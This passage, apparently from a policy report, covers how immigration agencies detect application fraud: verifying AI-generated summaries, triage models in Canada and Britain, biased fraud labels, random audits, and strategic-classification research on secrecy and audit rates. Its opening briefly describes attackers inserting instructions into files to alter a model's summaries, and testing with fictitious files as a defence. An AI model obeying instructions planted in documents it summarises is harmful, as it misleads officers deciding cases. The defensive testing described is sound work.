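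Comparing the output with the source catches many of the remaining errors, whether an attacker or the model caused them. The program can require an exact quotation and page number for every statement in a summary, and ordinary code can then confirm that the quotation appears on that page. This exposes invented facts but not omissions, so a separate process can list every date, place, injury and threat in the original and check which of them the summary lacks. An officer still has to judge whether a missing item matters, and should check the original before holding any inconsistency against the applicant.

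Agencies can test these defences with fictitious files, as they can with watchlists. Staff would run each file with and without harmless instructions inserted, and investigate whenever the summary changes.

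## Scoring applications for risk

Checking a diploma with a university or tracing an investor's fortune takes staff time, and no agency can do it for every file. Agencies therefore use triage, which sorts applications by apparent risk or simplicity to decide how closely officers examine each one. Officers have long done this by judgement or with simple rules. Some agencies now use statistical models built from past cases. These models depend on how well the agency recorded who had committed fraud.

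### How past cases become a score

Developers start with several years of closed files. They describe each file by features, such as the applicant's earlier travel and type of employer, and label it with its outcome, such as "fraud found" or "no fraud found". A program then searches for the feature weights that best reproduce the labels.

A logistic model, one of the simplest kinds, adds up the weights that apply to a file and turns the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). In an invented example, every file starts at −4, a lack of earlier travel adds 1, and an employer missing from the company register adds 2. An applicant with neither feature scores 1.8%, one with only the first scores 4.7%, and one with both scores 27%. Two fairly ordinary facts can thus combine into a high score.

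The agency then sets thresholds that sort the files into lanes. A file with a low score may get a quick look or automatic approval, while one with a high score goes to an investigator. The score only summarises the outcomes of similar past files, so like any other flag it does not show that the applicant lied.

### Three ways to use a triage model

An agency can give every application a risk rating, use a model only to approve simple cases, or search old fraud cases for patterns and send applications that match them to a separate unit. Mistakes affect different people in each design.

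| Design | What happens after a wrong result for an honest applicant | Which fraud gets through | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate every file | An investigation, or an officer who reads the file with suspicion | Fraud that resembles low-risk files | Britain's visa streaming and sham-marriage tools |
| Automate only approvals | An ordinary review and a longer wait | Fraud that resembles routine files | Canada's visitor visa and spousal models |
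| Search for known fraud patterns | A document check, which may clear the applicant | New kinds of fraud | Canada's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool |

Rating every file is the riskiest design for honest applicants, because the deciding officer may see the rating before reading the evidence. The other two designs hide the machine's risk assessment from that officer, but only if the agency is careful about what officers can infer.

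### Canada's automatic approvals

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using models in 2018 to sort visitor visa applications from China and India. It updated them in January 2022 and added a third model for all other countries. Officers wrote some of the models' rules, and data analysis produced others. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) gives an example of a simple case, an applicant whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years.

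If the model classifies an application as simple enough, it approves the applicant's eligibility, meaning they meet the conditions for the visa. An officer then checks admissibility, which covers security and criminal records, and makes the final decision. The models also sort the remaining files by complexity. IRCC found that officers and software together could assess the eligibility of simple files 87% faster.

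IRCC extended the approach to spouses and partners applying from inside Canada in 2021, and to those applying from abroad in May 2024. Eligibility matters more for this group because it includes whether the relationship is genuine, the question most open to fraud. An automatic approval can decide that question before an officer opens the file.

According to IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department*, software gives final approval to some electronic travel authorisations and did the same for some applications under an emergency programme for Ukrainians. In both cases, the software applies only rules that officers wrote. The department does not currently use any of these tools for citizenship applications.

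IRCC's main defence is that no tool can refuse an application or recommend a refusal. IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister, adds that officers are trained that the lack of an automatic approval is not in itself a reason to refuse. This safeguard means that a mistake by the model cannot by itself lead to a refusal. But applicants without automatic approval wait longer, and an officer may still wonder why a file did not qualify. The department could test whether its training works by withholding the model's eligibility result from officers on some files and comparing the refusal rates.

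Canada requires an impact assessment for tools that make or recommend decisions. The requirements increase with the tool's impact level, from 1 to 4, and IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) puts the visa and spousal models at level 2. At that level, at least one qualified expert must review the tool, and the department must publish the review or a plain summary, according to an assessment by IRCC (2023). These reviews can be narrow; for example, the peer review for the visa model does not cover everything in the federal directive on automated decisions, according to IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), the published record of that model's assessment.

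### Canada's search for fraud patterns

IRCC launched the Integrity Trends Analysis Tool in 2023, after pilots in 2020 and 2021, to look for fraud in applications for temporary residence. The tool searches for patterns in cases where officers confirmed, for example by checking a document and finding it false, that someone had tried to misuse a programme. The department uses these patterns to find new applications that may need verification.

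The results go to risk assessment units, which do work such as verifying documents and checking for fraud. Staff there decide whether to investigate, for example by asking a bank whether it issued a letter. IRCC's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system* explains that only these units know when the tool is scanning a type of application. The officer who decides the case sees the verification findings but not the tool's output.

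This arrangement reduces the risk that an officer will refuse someone because a computer flagged them. If the bank confirms the letter, the officer sees the confirmation but no risk score. The officer can still tell that someone thought the letter worth checking, but the units also verify documents without the tool's help, so a check does not reveal that the tool prompted it.

IRCC published the tool's impact assessment in December 2022 and rated the tool at level 2, the same as the visa models. It has also published *Peer Review for Integrity Trends Analysis Tool*, and Statistics Canada, the national statistics agency, reviewed the design. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) states that the tool automates "the identification and assessment of fraud risks" and produces risk profiles. That is broader than the pattern-finding the department describes to the public, although assessing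 a risk is not the same as deciding a case.

A review of a tool's design cannot show how many honest people it flags, because that depends on results from live use. IRCC says the tool has improved verification, but its public page does not give the number of applications flagged or the share that proved fraudulent. Publishing both figures would let outsiders calculate how many flags are correct without revealing any of the patterns the tool looks for. Immigration lawyers set up their own organisation to monitor such tools, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Lack of clarity on how immigration officials use automated tools*.

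### Why a model learns where officers looked

An agency records fraud only when an officer looks for it and finds it. Files that nobody checked usually count as honest in the data. A model trained on this data learns partly who commits fraud and partly whom officers checked in the past, and it cannot separate the two.

Suppose an agency receives 10,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 200 in each group are fraudulent. Officers can fully check 5,000 files. From habit they check 4,000 from A and 1,000 from B, picking at random within each group, and a full check always exposes fraud. They find 80 cases in A and 20 in B. If the agency labels all the other files "no fraud found", the recorded fraud rate is 0.8% in A and 0.2% in B. A model trained on those labels then rates group A as four times as risky as group B, although the true rate in both groups is 2%.

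The table shows what happens the next year if the fraud does not change.

| How the agency divides 5,000 checks | Checks in A | Checks in B | Fraud found in A | Fraud found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to recorded fraud | 4,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 20 |
| All in the group rated riskier | 5,000 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Equally | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50 | 50 |

If the agency divides its checks in proportion to recorded fraud, the new data repeat the old mistake exactly, and the model appears to have predicted the results well. If it sends every check to group A, the next model will learn to predict no fraud in group B. Officers find 100 fraudulent files however they divide the checks, so the total doesn't reveal the mistake. But in the first case, 3,920 honest people in group A go through a full check, compared with 980 in group B.

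Removing the group from the model's features may not help, because other features, such as the language of the documents, can stand in for it. Training the model only on files that officers checked is better. In the example, this gives the correct rate of 2% for both groups, from 80 cases in 4,000 files for A and 20 in 1,000 for B. But this works only because the officers chose files at random within each group. If they had picked the 1,000 most suspicious files in B and found 60 cases, B's rate would have been 6%, making it look three times as risky as A.

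Canada's tools have versions of this problem. The Integrity Trends Analysis Tool relies on confirmed fraud, which is a much better label than a refusal because officers refuse people for many reasons. But officers can confirm fraud only in the cases they check, so the tool will tend to find more of the kinds of fraud they already catch. The approval models can overlook honest applicants. If officers once refused honest visitors from some places too often, those visitors never got to show that they would have gone home on time, and few people from there have the earlier approvals that lead to faster processing.

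### Britain's visa streaming tool

The Home Office's streaming tool assigned colours to visa applications. Foxglove, a digital rights group, described a fast lane for green applications, a slow lane for yellow and the closest checks for red, according to ITPro's *Streaming AI for visa applications is biased, rights group claims*. Nationality was one of the factors the tool used, and the department admitted keeping a secret list of suspect nationalities.

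Campaigners argued that the tool created its own evidence. Applicants whose nationality was on the list were more likely to be refused, and those refusals then helped to decide which nationalities stayed on the list, as Still We Rise's *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020) explains. This is worse than the example of groups A and B, where officers recorded real fraud, because a refusal may reflect only the extra suspicion that the red rating caused.

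Foxglove and the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a campaign group, prepared to challenge the tool in court, and in August 2020 the home secretary stopped using it while the department redesigned it. The Home Office rejected the campaigners' description of the tool, and its lawyers wrote that the redesign did not mean it accepted their allegations, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office to end use of 'racist algorithm' for UK visa decisions*. No court ruled on the tool, so the strength of the feedback loop has not been measured, although the mechanism is plausible for any system that uses refusals in this way.

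Kapadia (2025), in *Immigration AI in 2025*, writes that the Home Office promised not to use nationality in the tool's replacements. In April 2025 the Home Office issued staff guidance on a newer system for family visas, which routes applications semi-automatically by their likely complexity (*Complexity Application Routing Solution (Family Migration)*, 2025). Whether this is more neutral than sorting by risk depends on the features the system uses, because a file may count as complex for the same reasons that officers once considered it suspicious.

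### Britain's sham-marriage tool

British registrars must tell the Home Office about any proposed marriage that could give a partner an immigration advantage. Since April 2019 a machine-learning model has sorted the referrals from England and Wales. Staff sort those from Scotland and Northern Ireland by hand, using the same risk factors.

The Home Office has disclosed three of the model's eight criteria: the registrar's observations of the couple, the number of flights they have taken together and the difference in their ages. The model gives each couple a "pass" or a "fail". Couples who pass can marry after the normal 28-day notice period. If a couple fails, the department extends the notice period and investigates, which may mean interviewing the partners separately. Couples who do not cooperate and have no good excuse are unlikely to get permission to marry.

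openDemocracy's *Thousands of couples face ‘humiliating’ Home Office sham marriage checks* obtained figures for 2016 to 2022, which include three years before the model arrived. Registry offices referred 107,432 cases, the department investigated about 15,000, and it found 1,319 to be shams. About 9% of investigations therefore ended in such a finding. The article's main figure, that only 1.2% of referrals were shams, does not measure how common sham marriages are, because nobody investigated the other 92,000 couples. Nor can the number of convictions fill the gap. Home Office teams secured only 11 between November 2018 and May 2024, but the department can also act against a couple without prosecuting them.

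The dispute over the model is about nationality. An internal assessment showed that couples with a Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian or Albanian partner failed 20% to 25% of the time, compared with about 15% for couples with a Pakistani partner and 10% for those with an Indian one. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Home Office algorithm to detect sham marriages may contain built-in discrimination* reported that the developers trained the model on three years of earlier referrals.

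Public Law Project, a legal charity, sought the undisclosed criteria but lost at the First-tier Tribunal in *Public Law Project v The Information Commissioner* (2023). The judges still accepted that "there will be some indirect discrimination", where a rule disadvantages one group without mentioning it. They did not find the model unlawful, because the case was about access to information and indirect discrimination can be lawful if the department justifies it. They also doubted that the criteria would explain the bias, because some of it could come from the referrals themselves.

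Reuben Binns, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, gave evidence in the case on how the bias could arise. If investigators once believed that a ten-year age gap was much more suspicious than a five-year one, they would have questioned couples with the larger gap harder and found more shams among them. The training data would then appear to confirm the belief. Registrars could also add bias through their observations if they find some cultures' ways of behaving as a couple odd.

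Binns also described a problem that better records would not solve. A large age gap might suggest a sham marriage in most communities but be normal in a small one. A model trained to be accurate overall would then be inaccurate for the small community. Developers could correct this by letting the model use nationality, which the Home Office says its model does not do. Excluding nationality prevents the model from using it to treat applicants unfairly, but can also hide this inaccuracy.

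The Home Office maintains that the system "is not indirectly biased". According to its assessment, couples with a partner of one of the four nationalities are more likely to show the combination of criteria that produces a fail. The department introduced the model partly to reduce the explicit discrimination that its earlier rules could cause. Binns accepted that sham marriages might be more common among some nationalities. The fail rates could reflect bias or a real difference in how common sham marriages are. Investigating more of the couples who failed would not show which, because it would reveal nothing about the couples who passed.

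The charity threatened a court challenge in February 2023, questioning among other things whether an official reviews every case the tool fails. In June 2023 the department updated its guidance on when staff may use nationality in risk profiles with a minister's authorisation (Home Office, *Marriage and civil partnership referral and investigation scheme*, 2023). In February 2024 an Upper Tribunal judge dismissed the charity's appeal over the criteria, finding no legal error in the first ruling (*Public Law Project v Information Commissioner*, 2024). Chiusi's *Automated Discrimination* (2026), a report for Open Rights Group, still lists the tool among Home Office systems in trial or use.

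### Why a fast lane attracts imitators

The members of a fast lane may be very honest when an agency creates it, because the agency chose them for their good records, but the lane then gives dishonest applicants a reason to look like them. If earlier travel leads to automatic approval, an agent can send clients on a cheap trip first, or buy the identity of someone who has already travelled. If a large employer's name leads to automatic approval, forged letters from that employer become more valuable. IRCC recognises this danger and has warned that it may keep a tool's rules secret, which it has done for one set of rules.

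The agency may not notice the change. Officers do not check fast-lane files for the fraud that the lane now attracts, so the records still show almost none. If the agency retrains the model on those records, the lane will look even safer and may grow. In Canada's visa system, the officer who still reviews these files checks for security and criminality concerns, which would not normally expose a false job letter.

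A fast lane is safer when it depends on facts the agency already holds, because an applicant can type a false salary into a form much more easily than add a past visa to the government's records. The agency should also confirm by face comparison or fingerprint that the applicant is the person who held that visa. These measures don't protect against someone who behaves honestly on one trip to qualify for the next, so the agency still has to check applications in the fast lane.

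### Measuring errors with random checks

To find out what a triage system misses, an agency has to check a random sample of files from every lane as fully as if each had raised suspicion. Canada does part of this by giving full human review to a share of the visa applications that its model would approve. IRCC's 2022 account does not report the size of that share or what the reviews found.

Suppose a system puts 80,000 of 100,000 applications in a fast lane and the other 20,000 in a lane for close examination. The agency randomly picks 2,000 files from each lane and checks them fully.

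| Lane | Applications | Random full checks | Fraud found | Estimated fraud in the lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 80,000 | 2,000 | 10 (0.5%) | 400 |
| Close examination | 20,000 | 2,000 | 120 (6%) | 1,200 |

These checks give the agency three figures that it cannot get from ordinary casework. The base rate of fraud is 1.6%, or 1,600 of 100,000 applications. The missed-fraud rate is 25%, because the system sends 400 of the 1,600 fraudulent applications to the fast lane. The false-alarm rate is 19%, because the system sends 18,800 of the 98,400 honest applicants to close examination. The agency can calculate the same figures for each nationality to find out whether honest people from some countries face more checks than others.

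Small samples leave a wide margin of error. With only ten cases found in the fast lane, the true number there could plausibly be from about 190 to 740, and the missed-fraud rate from about 14% to 38%. If n random checks find no fraud, the agency can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. In a lane of 80,000 files, there could still be up to about 240 fraudulent ones after 1,000 random checks found none.

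The sample also corrects the training data. Each randomly checked fast-lane file represents 40 others like it, and each file from the other lane represents 10, so developers can weight them accordingly when they retrain the model. In the example of groups A and B, 500 random checks per group should find about 10 cases in each.

To keep officers' judgement from influencing the random sample, a computer should pick the files, and the staff who check them should not know which lane they came from. The staff should contact the issuers of important documents, because a quick reading would miss the same forgeries as the model. Even then, the measured amount of fraud is a minimum, since a full check can miss a genuine passport obtained with false papers. Random checks also discourage fraud, but the agency would need them to measure it even if nobody knew about them.

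The 4,000 checks in this example would delay 4% of applicants, including honest ones, and the agency should ensure that being selected leaves no mark on their records. Random checks are harder to justify for marriages, where an investigation is intrusive and British guidance treats a fail as reasonable suspicion that the relationship is not genuine. The Home Office could instead wait until the foreign spouse applies for permission to stay, and closely examine a random sample of those applications, including ones from couples who had passed. Couples would be questioned when they already have to prove their relationship, and the department would learn whether the four nationalities fail more often because of more sham marriages or only because of more suspicion.

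## How applicants respond to the rules, and what to keep secret

Random checks show how much fraud gets past a rule today, but applicants change what they submit once they learn what the rule rewards. Strategic classification is the theory of decision rules whose subjects respond this way. It helps an agency work out which rules will stay effective, what it can safely publish and how often it has to check applications.

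### A game in which the agency moves first

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) describes a game in which an agency first publishes its rule for accepting or refusing applications. Each applicant, knowing the rule, can then change what they submit, with the effort and money required depending on the size of the change. They do so only if acceptance is worth more to them than that effort and money. The agency tries to classify as many applicants correctly as it can, judged by their circumstances before the change. The best rule is therefore the one that is most accurate after applicants have responded, which may differ from the rule that best fits past files.

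In their example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do better. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of books that nobody reads.

Applicants can respond to the rules in welcome ways. Someone who has to prove their English may become better qualified by taking lessons, or may just memorise the answers to a leaked test. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, use "gaming" only for responses that make people look more eligible than they are. Under their definition, someone who reads a published rule and sends better evidence to avoid a wrong refusal isn't gaming.

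### What a higher pass mark does to honest applicants

Suppose an agency scores applicants and wants to accept everyone with a true score of 70 or more. For each applicant, passing is worth the trouble of faking up to ten points. If the pass mark is 70, anyone with a true score between 60 and 70 gains by faking the difference. If the agency raises the mark to 80, these people would have to fake more than ten points, so they give up. But people between 70 and 80, who deserve to pass, must now fake points or fail.

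The table shows the results for 1,000 applicants whose true scores are spread evenly from 50 to 100.

| Pass mark | Who exaggerates | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| 70 | Everyone who gains by it | 200 | 0 |
| 80 | Everyone who gains by it | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | Nobody | 0 | 200 |

The third row looks perfect to the agency, but it depends on 200 qualified people exaggerating by an average of five points. If they answer honestly, they fail, as in the fourth row. Relying on exaggeration is worse in immigration than in most other settings, because an exaggeration can itself be a reason to refuse an application.

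In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the "social burden" as the average cost to qualified people of passing. They proved, under fairly general assumptions about costs, that an institution can't make its decisions more accurate in this way without increasing the burden. They also showed that the burden can fall hardest on disadvantaged groups, and that the gap widens as the institution's accuracy improves. In the example, if each point costs some people 2 instead of 1, they can add fewer than five points, so those with true scores between 70 and 75 will fail at a mark of 80 even if they are willing to exaggerate.

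Milli and colleagues recommend considering pass marks between the two extremes. At a mark of 75, 100 unqualified people would pass and 100 qualified people would have to exaggerate to pass. The trade-off is this harsh because the agency in the example can only move the pass mark. An agency that can also check what people submit has a way to stop fakes without asking more of honest applicants.

### Whether secrecy stops gaming

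The usual argument for secrecy is that details of fraudsters' techniques could help others evade detection. Canada's immigration department gave this reason when it declined to tell journalists how fraudsters use AI, according to New Canadian Media's *AI is reshaping both sides of Canada’s immigration fraud battle*.

Evidence suggests that publishing a formula can lead people to game it. Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a score Colombia used to decide who qualified for social programmes. After the government released the formula to local officials, the number of households began to jump sharply exactly at the eligibility threshold. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that local politicians were involved.

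Secrecy, however, works only until applicants learn the rules. Hardt and colleagues wrote that it "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the results. An agent with many clients is better placed to do this than a lone applicant, who learns nothing until the agency refuses them. If the agent knows that a secret pass mark lies somewhere between 60 and 100, the first client can try 80, the second 70 or 90 depending on the result, and so on. Each result halves the range, so six clients are enough to find the mark to within a point. Real rules have more parts and take longer to learn, but some agents file hundreds of applications.

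Applicants who pool their results can work out a hidden rule. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) simulated applicants who knew that one of several rules was in use and told each other what they had submitted and whether they had passed. If the results are enough to tell the rules apart, hiding the rule should eventually have the same effect as publishing it.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) measured how keeping a decision rule secret affects its error rate. The study used 20,222 loan applications from the lending site Prosper and a rule designed to withstand gaming. Simulated applicants either knew the rule or inferred it from other people's results. When each applicant could see only a few results, the lender's error rate was about 9 percentage points higher than if it had published the rule. When each could see 4,096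 results, the error rate was still about 4 points higher.

Honest people with few contacts did worst. When applicants had only a few results to learn from, about half of the creditworthy ones whom the lender would have accepted under an open rule failed under the secret one. In one simulated case, a woman would have got the loan by reporting her true details. But the lender had refused nearly all of her contacts, so she guessed the rule wrongly, changed her details and was refused.

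This happened partly because the lender set a strict rule, assuming that everyone would adjust to it. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases in which secrecy reduced errors, so their result is a warning against combining a strict rule with secrecy, as an agency would if it raised the pass mark to 80 and told nobody.

Secrecy can also make applicants harder to predict. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) considers people who respond to a weighted average of past rules, as students do when they prepare for last year's admission standard. In the worst case, the decision-maker can make 1/(1 − γ) times as many mistakes, where γ, between 0 and 1, measures how long people remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, that is ten times as many.

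An agency can also reveal part of a rule. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) gives cases where partial disclosure is the most accurate policy, and notes that full disclosure is sometimes better than secrecy. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies a decision-maker who announces several possible rules and privately picks one. It assumes that people prepare for whichever rule is worst for them. In general, the most accurate policy involved some ambiguity but not complete secrecy.

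A visa office could use this idea by announcing that it will contact either the employer or the bank about each application, without saying which. A forger would then need two fakes that pass a check, while an honest applicant would have no extra work. Keeping people uncertain about the eligibility criteria would be a mistake, because honest applicants would have to prepare for every version. The worst-case assumption may also fail for desperate people, who may send one good fake and hope the office checks the other document.

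### What to publish and what to withhold

Cofone and Strandburg list four conditions that must all hold before publishing a detail can seriously increase gaming:

1. The measure is an imperfect stand-in for what the agency really wants to know.
2. The detail concerns something that applicants can change.
3. The change is cheap enough to be worth making.
4. The change improves the result without making the person more eligible.

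The check on a passport chip fails the first and third conditions. Anyone can read how it works, but a forger still can't produce the country's signature. The check against past visas fails the second condition, because applicants can't alter the agency's own records. A rule that flags any phone number in more than five files meets all four, since an agent who knows the rule will buy more SIM cards.

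The table applies these conditions to the information that a visa office holds.

| Information | Would it help a forger? | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility criteria and accepted evidence | Somewhat, but honest people need it to apply | Everyone |
| Error rates, and results by nationality | No | Everyone |
| The share of files the office checks at random | No, and a high share deters fraud | Everyone |
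| Reasons for a refusal | Somewhat | The applicant |
| Thresholds, weights and patterns that raise a flag | Yes | Staff who need them and an independent overseer |
| Which files the office will check next | Yes | Only the staff who run the checks |

An office can often give its reasons for refusing an application without revealing how it detected the deception. Suppose software flags an employer's letter because its layout matches 30 others, and the employer then says that it never wrote the letter. The office can tell the applicant about the employer's denial, which is what the applicant needs to answer, without mentioning the layout. If the layout is the only evidence, the office doesn't yet have a good reason to refuse. Whether a court may rely on evidence that the applicant never sees is a separate question.

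Cofone and Strandburg argue that officials may also cite the risk of gaming to hide an inaccurate or biased system. They would therefore require every agency to publish its error rates and its results for different groups, which applicants can't exploit. If errors fell much more heavily on one group, the agency would have to justify this or disclose more. In their view, an agency that can't produce any error rates fails a minimum standard. They accept that a secret rule is sometimes best because a fairer rule that resists gaming would cost too much, but they want an oversight body to see the details.

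### When cheating does not pay

In this section, an audit means a check thorough enough to expose a fake, such as asking the issuer about a document. Call the value of the status V, the penalty for a detected fake L, the cost of faking c, the chance of an audit q and the chance that an audit exposes the fake d. The fake fails with probability qd, so someone who doesn't qualify can expect to gain

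(1 − qd)V − qdL − c

An unqualified person who doesn't cheat gains nothing. Cheating therefore fails to pay when this expression is zero or less, which means that

qd ≥ (V − c)/(V + L)

Suppose the status is worth 100, the penalty is 50 and audits expose 80% of the fakes they examine. If a fake costs 10, qd must be at least 90/150, or 0.6, so the agency has to audit 75% of applications. If a fake costs 70, qd needs to be only 0.2, so the agency has to audit only 25%. The table shows the effect of other changes.

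| Situation | Cost of a fake | Penalty | Fakes that an audit exposes | Audits needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 50 | 80% | 75% |
| Better audits | 10 | 50 | 95% | 63% |
| Worse audits | 10 | 50 | 50% | Impossible |
| Heavier penalty | 10 | 200 | 80% | 38% |
| Evidence that is harder to fake | 70 | 50 | 80% | 25% |

If audits expose only half of the fakes, cheating is still worthwhile for applicants even when the agency audits everyone. Raising the cost of faking always deters cheating more than raising the penalty by the same amount, because a forger bears the cost every time and the penalty only when caught.

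An agency that can't audit most of its files will therefore usually gain more by asking for evidence that is hard to fake. The evidence must also be easy for honest applicants to provide, or the requirement will only add to the burden on them. A tax record that the office fetches from another department is a good example. An honest applicant has to do nothing, while a forger would have to bribe an official or pay tax for years on an income that doesn't exist. Ten notarised letters are a bad example, because they are about as much trouble for honest applicants as for forgers.

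Lawyers disagree about how much AI matters to immigration fraud, and the formula helps explain why. The Canadian department confirmed to New Canadian Media that it had found fraudulent applications made with AI, but the immigration lawyer Amandeep Hayer told the outlet that people who intend to commit fraud will find a way with or without it. Hayer is nearly right about fakes that were already cheap, since cutting their cost from 10 to 1 raises the necessary audit rate only from 75% to 83%. But if AI cuts the cost of a difficult fake from 70 to 10, the necessary rate triples from 25% to 75%.

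Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) derived the same condition in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, using a more general model in which people can also qualify honestly. In their example, earning a credential costs 0.6 and faking a statement of assets costs 0.2, and someone caught with a fake loses another 2. If the agency detects 5% of fakes, the expected cost of faking is 0.2 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.3, so the person fakes. If it detects 40%, the expected cost is 1.0, so the person earns the credential.

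Making the honest route cheaper can replace some audits. If an applicant can qualify by taking a language course that costs h, and h is less than V, faking is not worthwhile when qd is at least (h − c)/(V + L). With a course that costs 40 and the other figures at their starting values, the agency has to audit 25% of applications instead of 75%. Making language courses cheaper may therefore prevent more fraud than hiring more investigators.

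### People whom audits do not deter

The formula describes a person who weighs the risks and bears the consequences. Many applicants don't fit this description.

Status may be worth 1,000 on the same scale to someone who fears torture or death at home. If a fake costs 10, deterring that person would require a 94% chance that a fake is audited and exposed (qd). Audits that expose 80% of fakes can't reach that level, even if the agency audited every application. Harsher penalties would barely deter such people, but would add to the harm when the agency wrongly accused a genuine refugee. For asylum claims, an agency should rely on establishing the facts and expect little from deterrence.

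Other applicants don't know that their file contains a fake, so penalties can't deter them. New Canadian Media reported on international students who said they didn't know that the college acceptance letters a consultant had given them were false.

Agents who take their fee in advance lose nothing when the immigration agency refuses a client. They can also reuse their work, so a template that costs 70 to make costs 0.70 per client if 100 clients use it. To deter agents, the agency needs to require evidence that they would have to fake separately for each client, and to trace forgeries back to their suppliers.

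An agent who files many forged applications is easier to catch than a lone cheat. If the agency audits 5% of files at random and each audit has an 80% chance of exposing a fake, a lone cheat has a 4% chance of being caught. If one agent sends 40 forged files, the agency has an 80% chance of catching at least one. Staff can then search for other files that share the agent's details. In a 2019 case that the Toronto lawyer Mary Lam described to New Canadian Media, officials linked many applications through a single credit card and found dozens of files with recycled bank statements and employment papers. A few random audits combined with a search for links can expose an agent even when the audit rate is too low to deter individual applicants.

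Applicants must also know roughly how likely an audit is. If an agent tells clients that the office never checks, they will act as though the audit rate were zero. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti argue that hidden audits generally deter no better than announced ones at the same cost, because people respond to the audit rate they expect. An office should therefore publish its audit rate and keep secret only which files it will audit.

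### How to share out audits

In *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020) studied an agency that accepts everyone above a pass mark but has too few investigators to check them all. They call an answer suspicious if it earns a pass but someone with the same verified records could truthfully give an answer that fails. Auditing every suspicious answer with the same probability leaves people the least incentive to lie, because if the agency audited some of these answers less often, liars would switch to them.

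With 200 audits for 1,000 suspicious answers, each answer has a 20% chance of an audit. The penalty would then have to be at least four times the value of the status to remove the expected gain from lying. The method also assumes that the agency knows which answers could be false. An applicant can't lie about an age that is already in the agency's records, so auditing that answer would waste an audit.

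Estornell and colleagues assumed that lying costs nothing and that an audit always finds the truth. When some evidence is harder to fake, the agency should audit it less. In the earlier example, it would have to check 75% of the letters that cost 10 to fake but only 25% of the records that cost 70. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti's model sets a separate audit rate for each kind of evidence. If an applicant can fake either a job letter or a bank statement, checking more job letters moves the fraud to bank statements, so the agency has to cover both at once.

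Even a well-run audit sometimes accuses an honest person. Suppose this happens in 3% of audits of honest applicants. At an audit rate of 75%, the agency would wrongly accuse 2.25% of honest applicants. Auditing everyone would raise this to 3% without deterring anyone else, because the 75% rate already makes cheating not worthwhile. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti conclude that the best audit rate is the lowest one that deters gaming.

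Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also found that institutions and society prefer different ways of reaching the same level of deterrence. An institution that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations saves money by checking rarely and punishing severely. In the earlier example, a penalty of 200 would halve the number of audits, so the agency would wrongly accuse half as many honest people. But each one it refused and punished would lose 300 instead of 150, counting both the status and the penalty, so the average loss would be the same. They favour more checks and lighter penalties because they assume that harm grows faster than the size of the penalty. This seems right for immigration, where a long ban can separate a family.

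### Limits on repeated attempts

An agent learns fastest when each attempt is free and gives an immediate, precise result. A portal that shows applicants the fraud score of an uploaded document lets a forger edit the file until the score falls. The portal should instead show applicants faults they can fix, such as a dark or blurred picture, and run its fraud checks later.

Limits on the number of attempts should not block people who are correcting mistakes. An honest person may upload the same bank statement three times because the first two scans were unreadable. Someone testing the system is more likely to send a series of applications for different people, each with one detail changed. The agency can look for this pattern among applications that share an agent, a device or a payment account. It can then slow down those submissions or check them more closely without affecting other applicants.

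A higher fee for each new application is a poor substitute. Agents can pass it on to their clients, and it falls hardest on poor people who apply again after a wrong refusal.

If an agency uses a commercial detector that anyone can buy, forgers can test their work on it in private as often as they like, without using the agency's portal. The agency can reduce this risk by adjusting the detector to the documents it handles and combining it with checks that forgers can't reproduce, such as asking the issuer whether a document is real.

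### Testing the system as an attacker would

A good way to find out how easily people can beat a check is to pay some of them to try. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight report an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Participants installed an app that guessed traits such as income from how they used their phones. Some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if, for example, the app guessed that they had a high income. The researchers also paid people to change particular phone habits, which let them estimate how hard each one was to fake. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to manipulate than incoming ones, and simple measures were easier than complex ones.

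When the researchers then told some participants how the model worked, the accuracy of standard models fell by 23% on average. The accuracy of a model that gave less weight to habits that were easy to fake fell by only about 8%. The rewards were small and no professional agents took part, so a visa system could lose more accuracy. The experiment still shows that an agency can measure the value of secrecy before it launches a system.

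An immigration agency could copy the design with invented applicants. It would pay testers for each fake that passes and record the time and money they spent, to estimate c for each type of evidence. One group of testers would know the full rule and the other only what the public knows. If the informed group did little better, the agency would have no good reason to keep the rule secret. Honest volunteers should go through the same process, because a system that stops every tester may also stop many honest applicants.

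Tests run before launch become out of date as forgers learn. After launch, staff can keep sending fictitious files through the live system, as they can with watchlists, and look for the kind of bunching that appeared in Colombia. If a visa requires a salary of £40,000, the agency can compare how many applicants declare slightly more than that with how many declare slightly less. A jump at the threshold may be innocent, since some employers raise a worker's pay to qualify for the visa. The agency can check a random sample of the salaries just above the threshold against tax records to see whether employers paid them.

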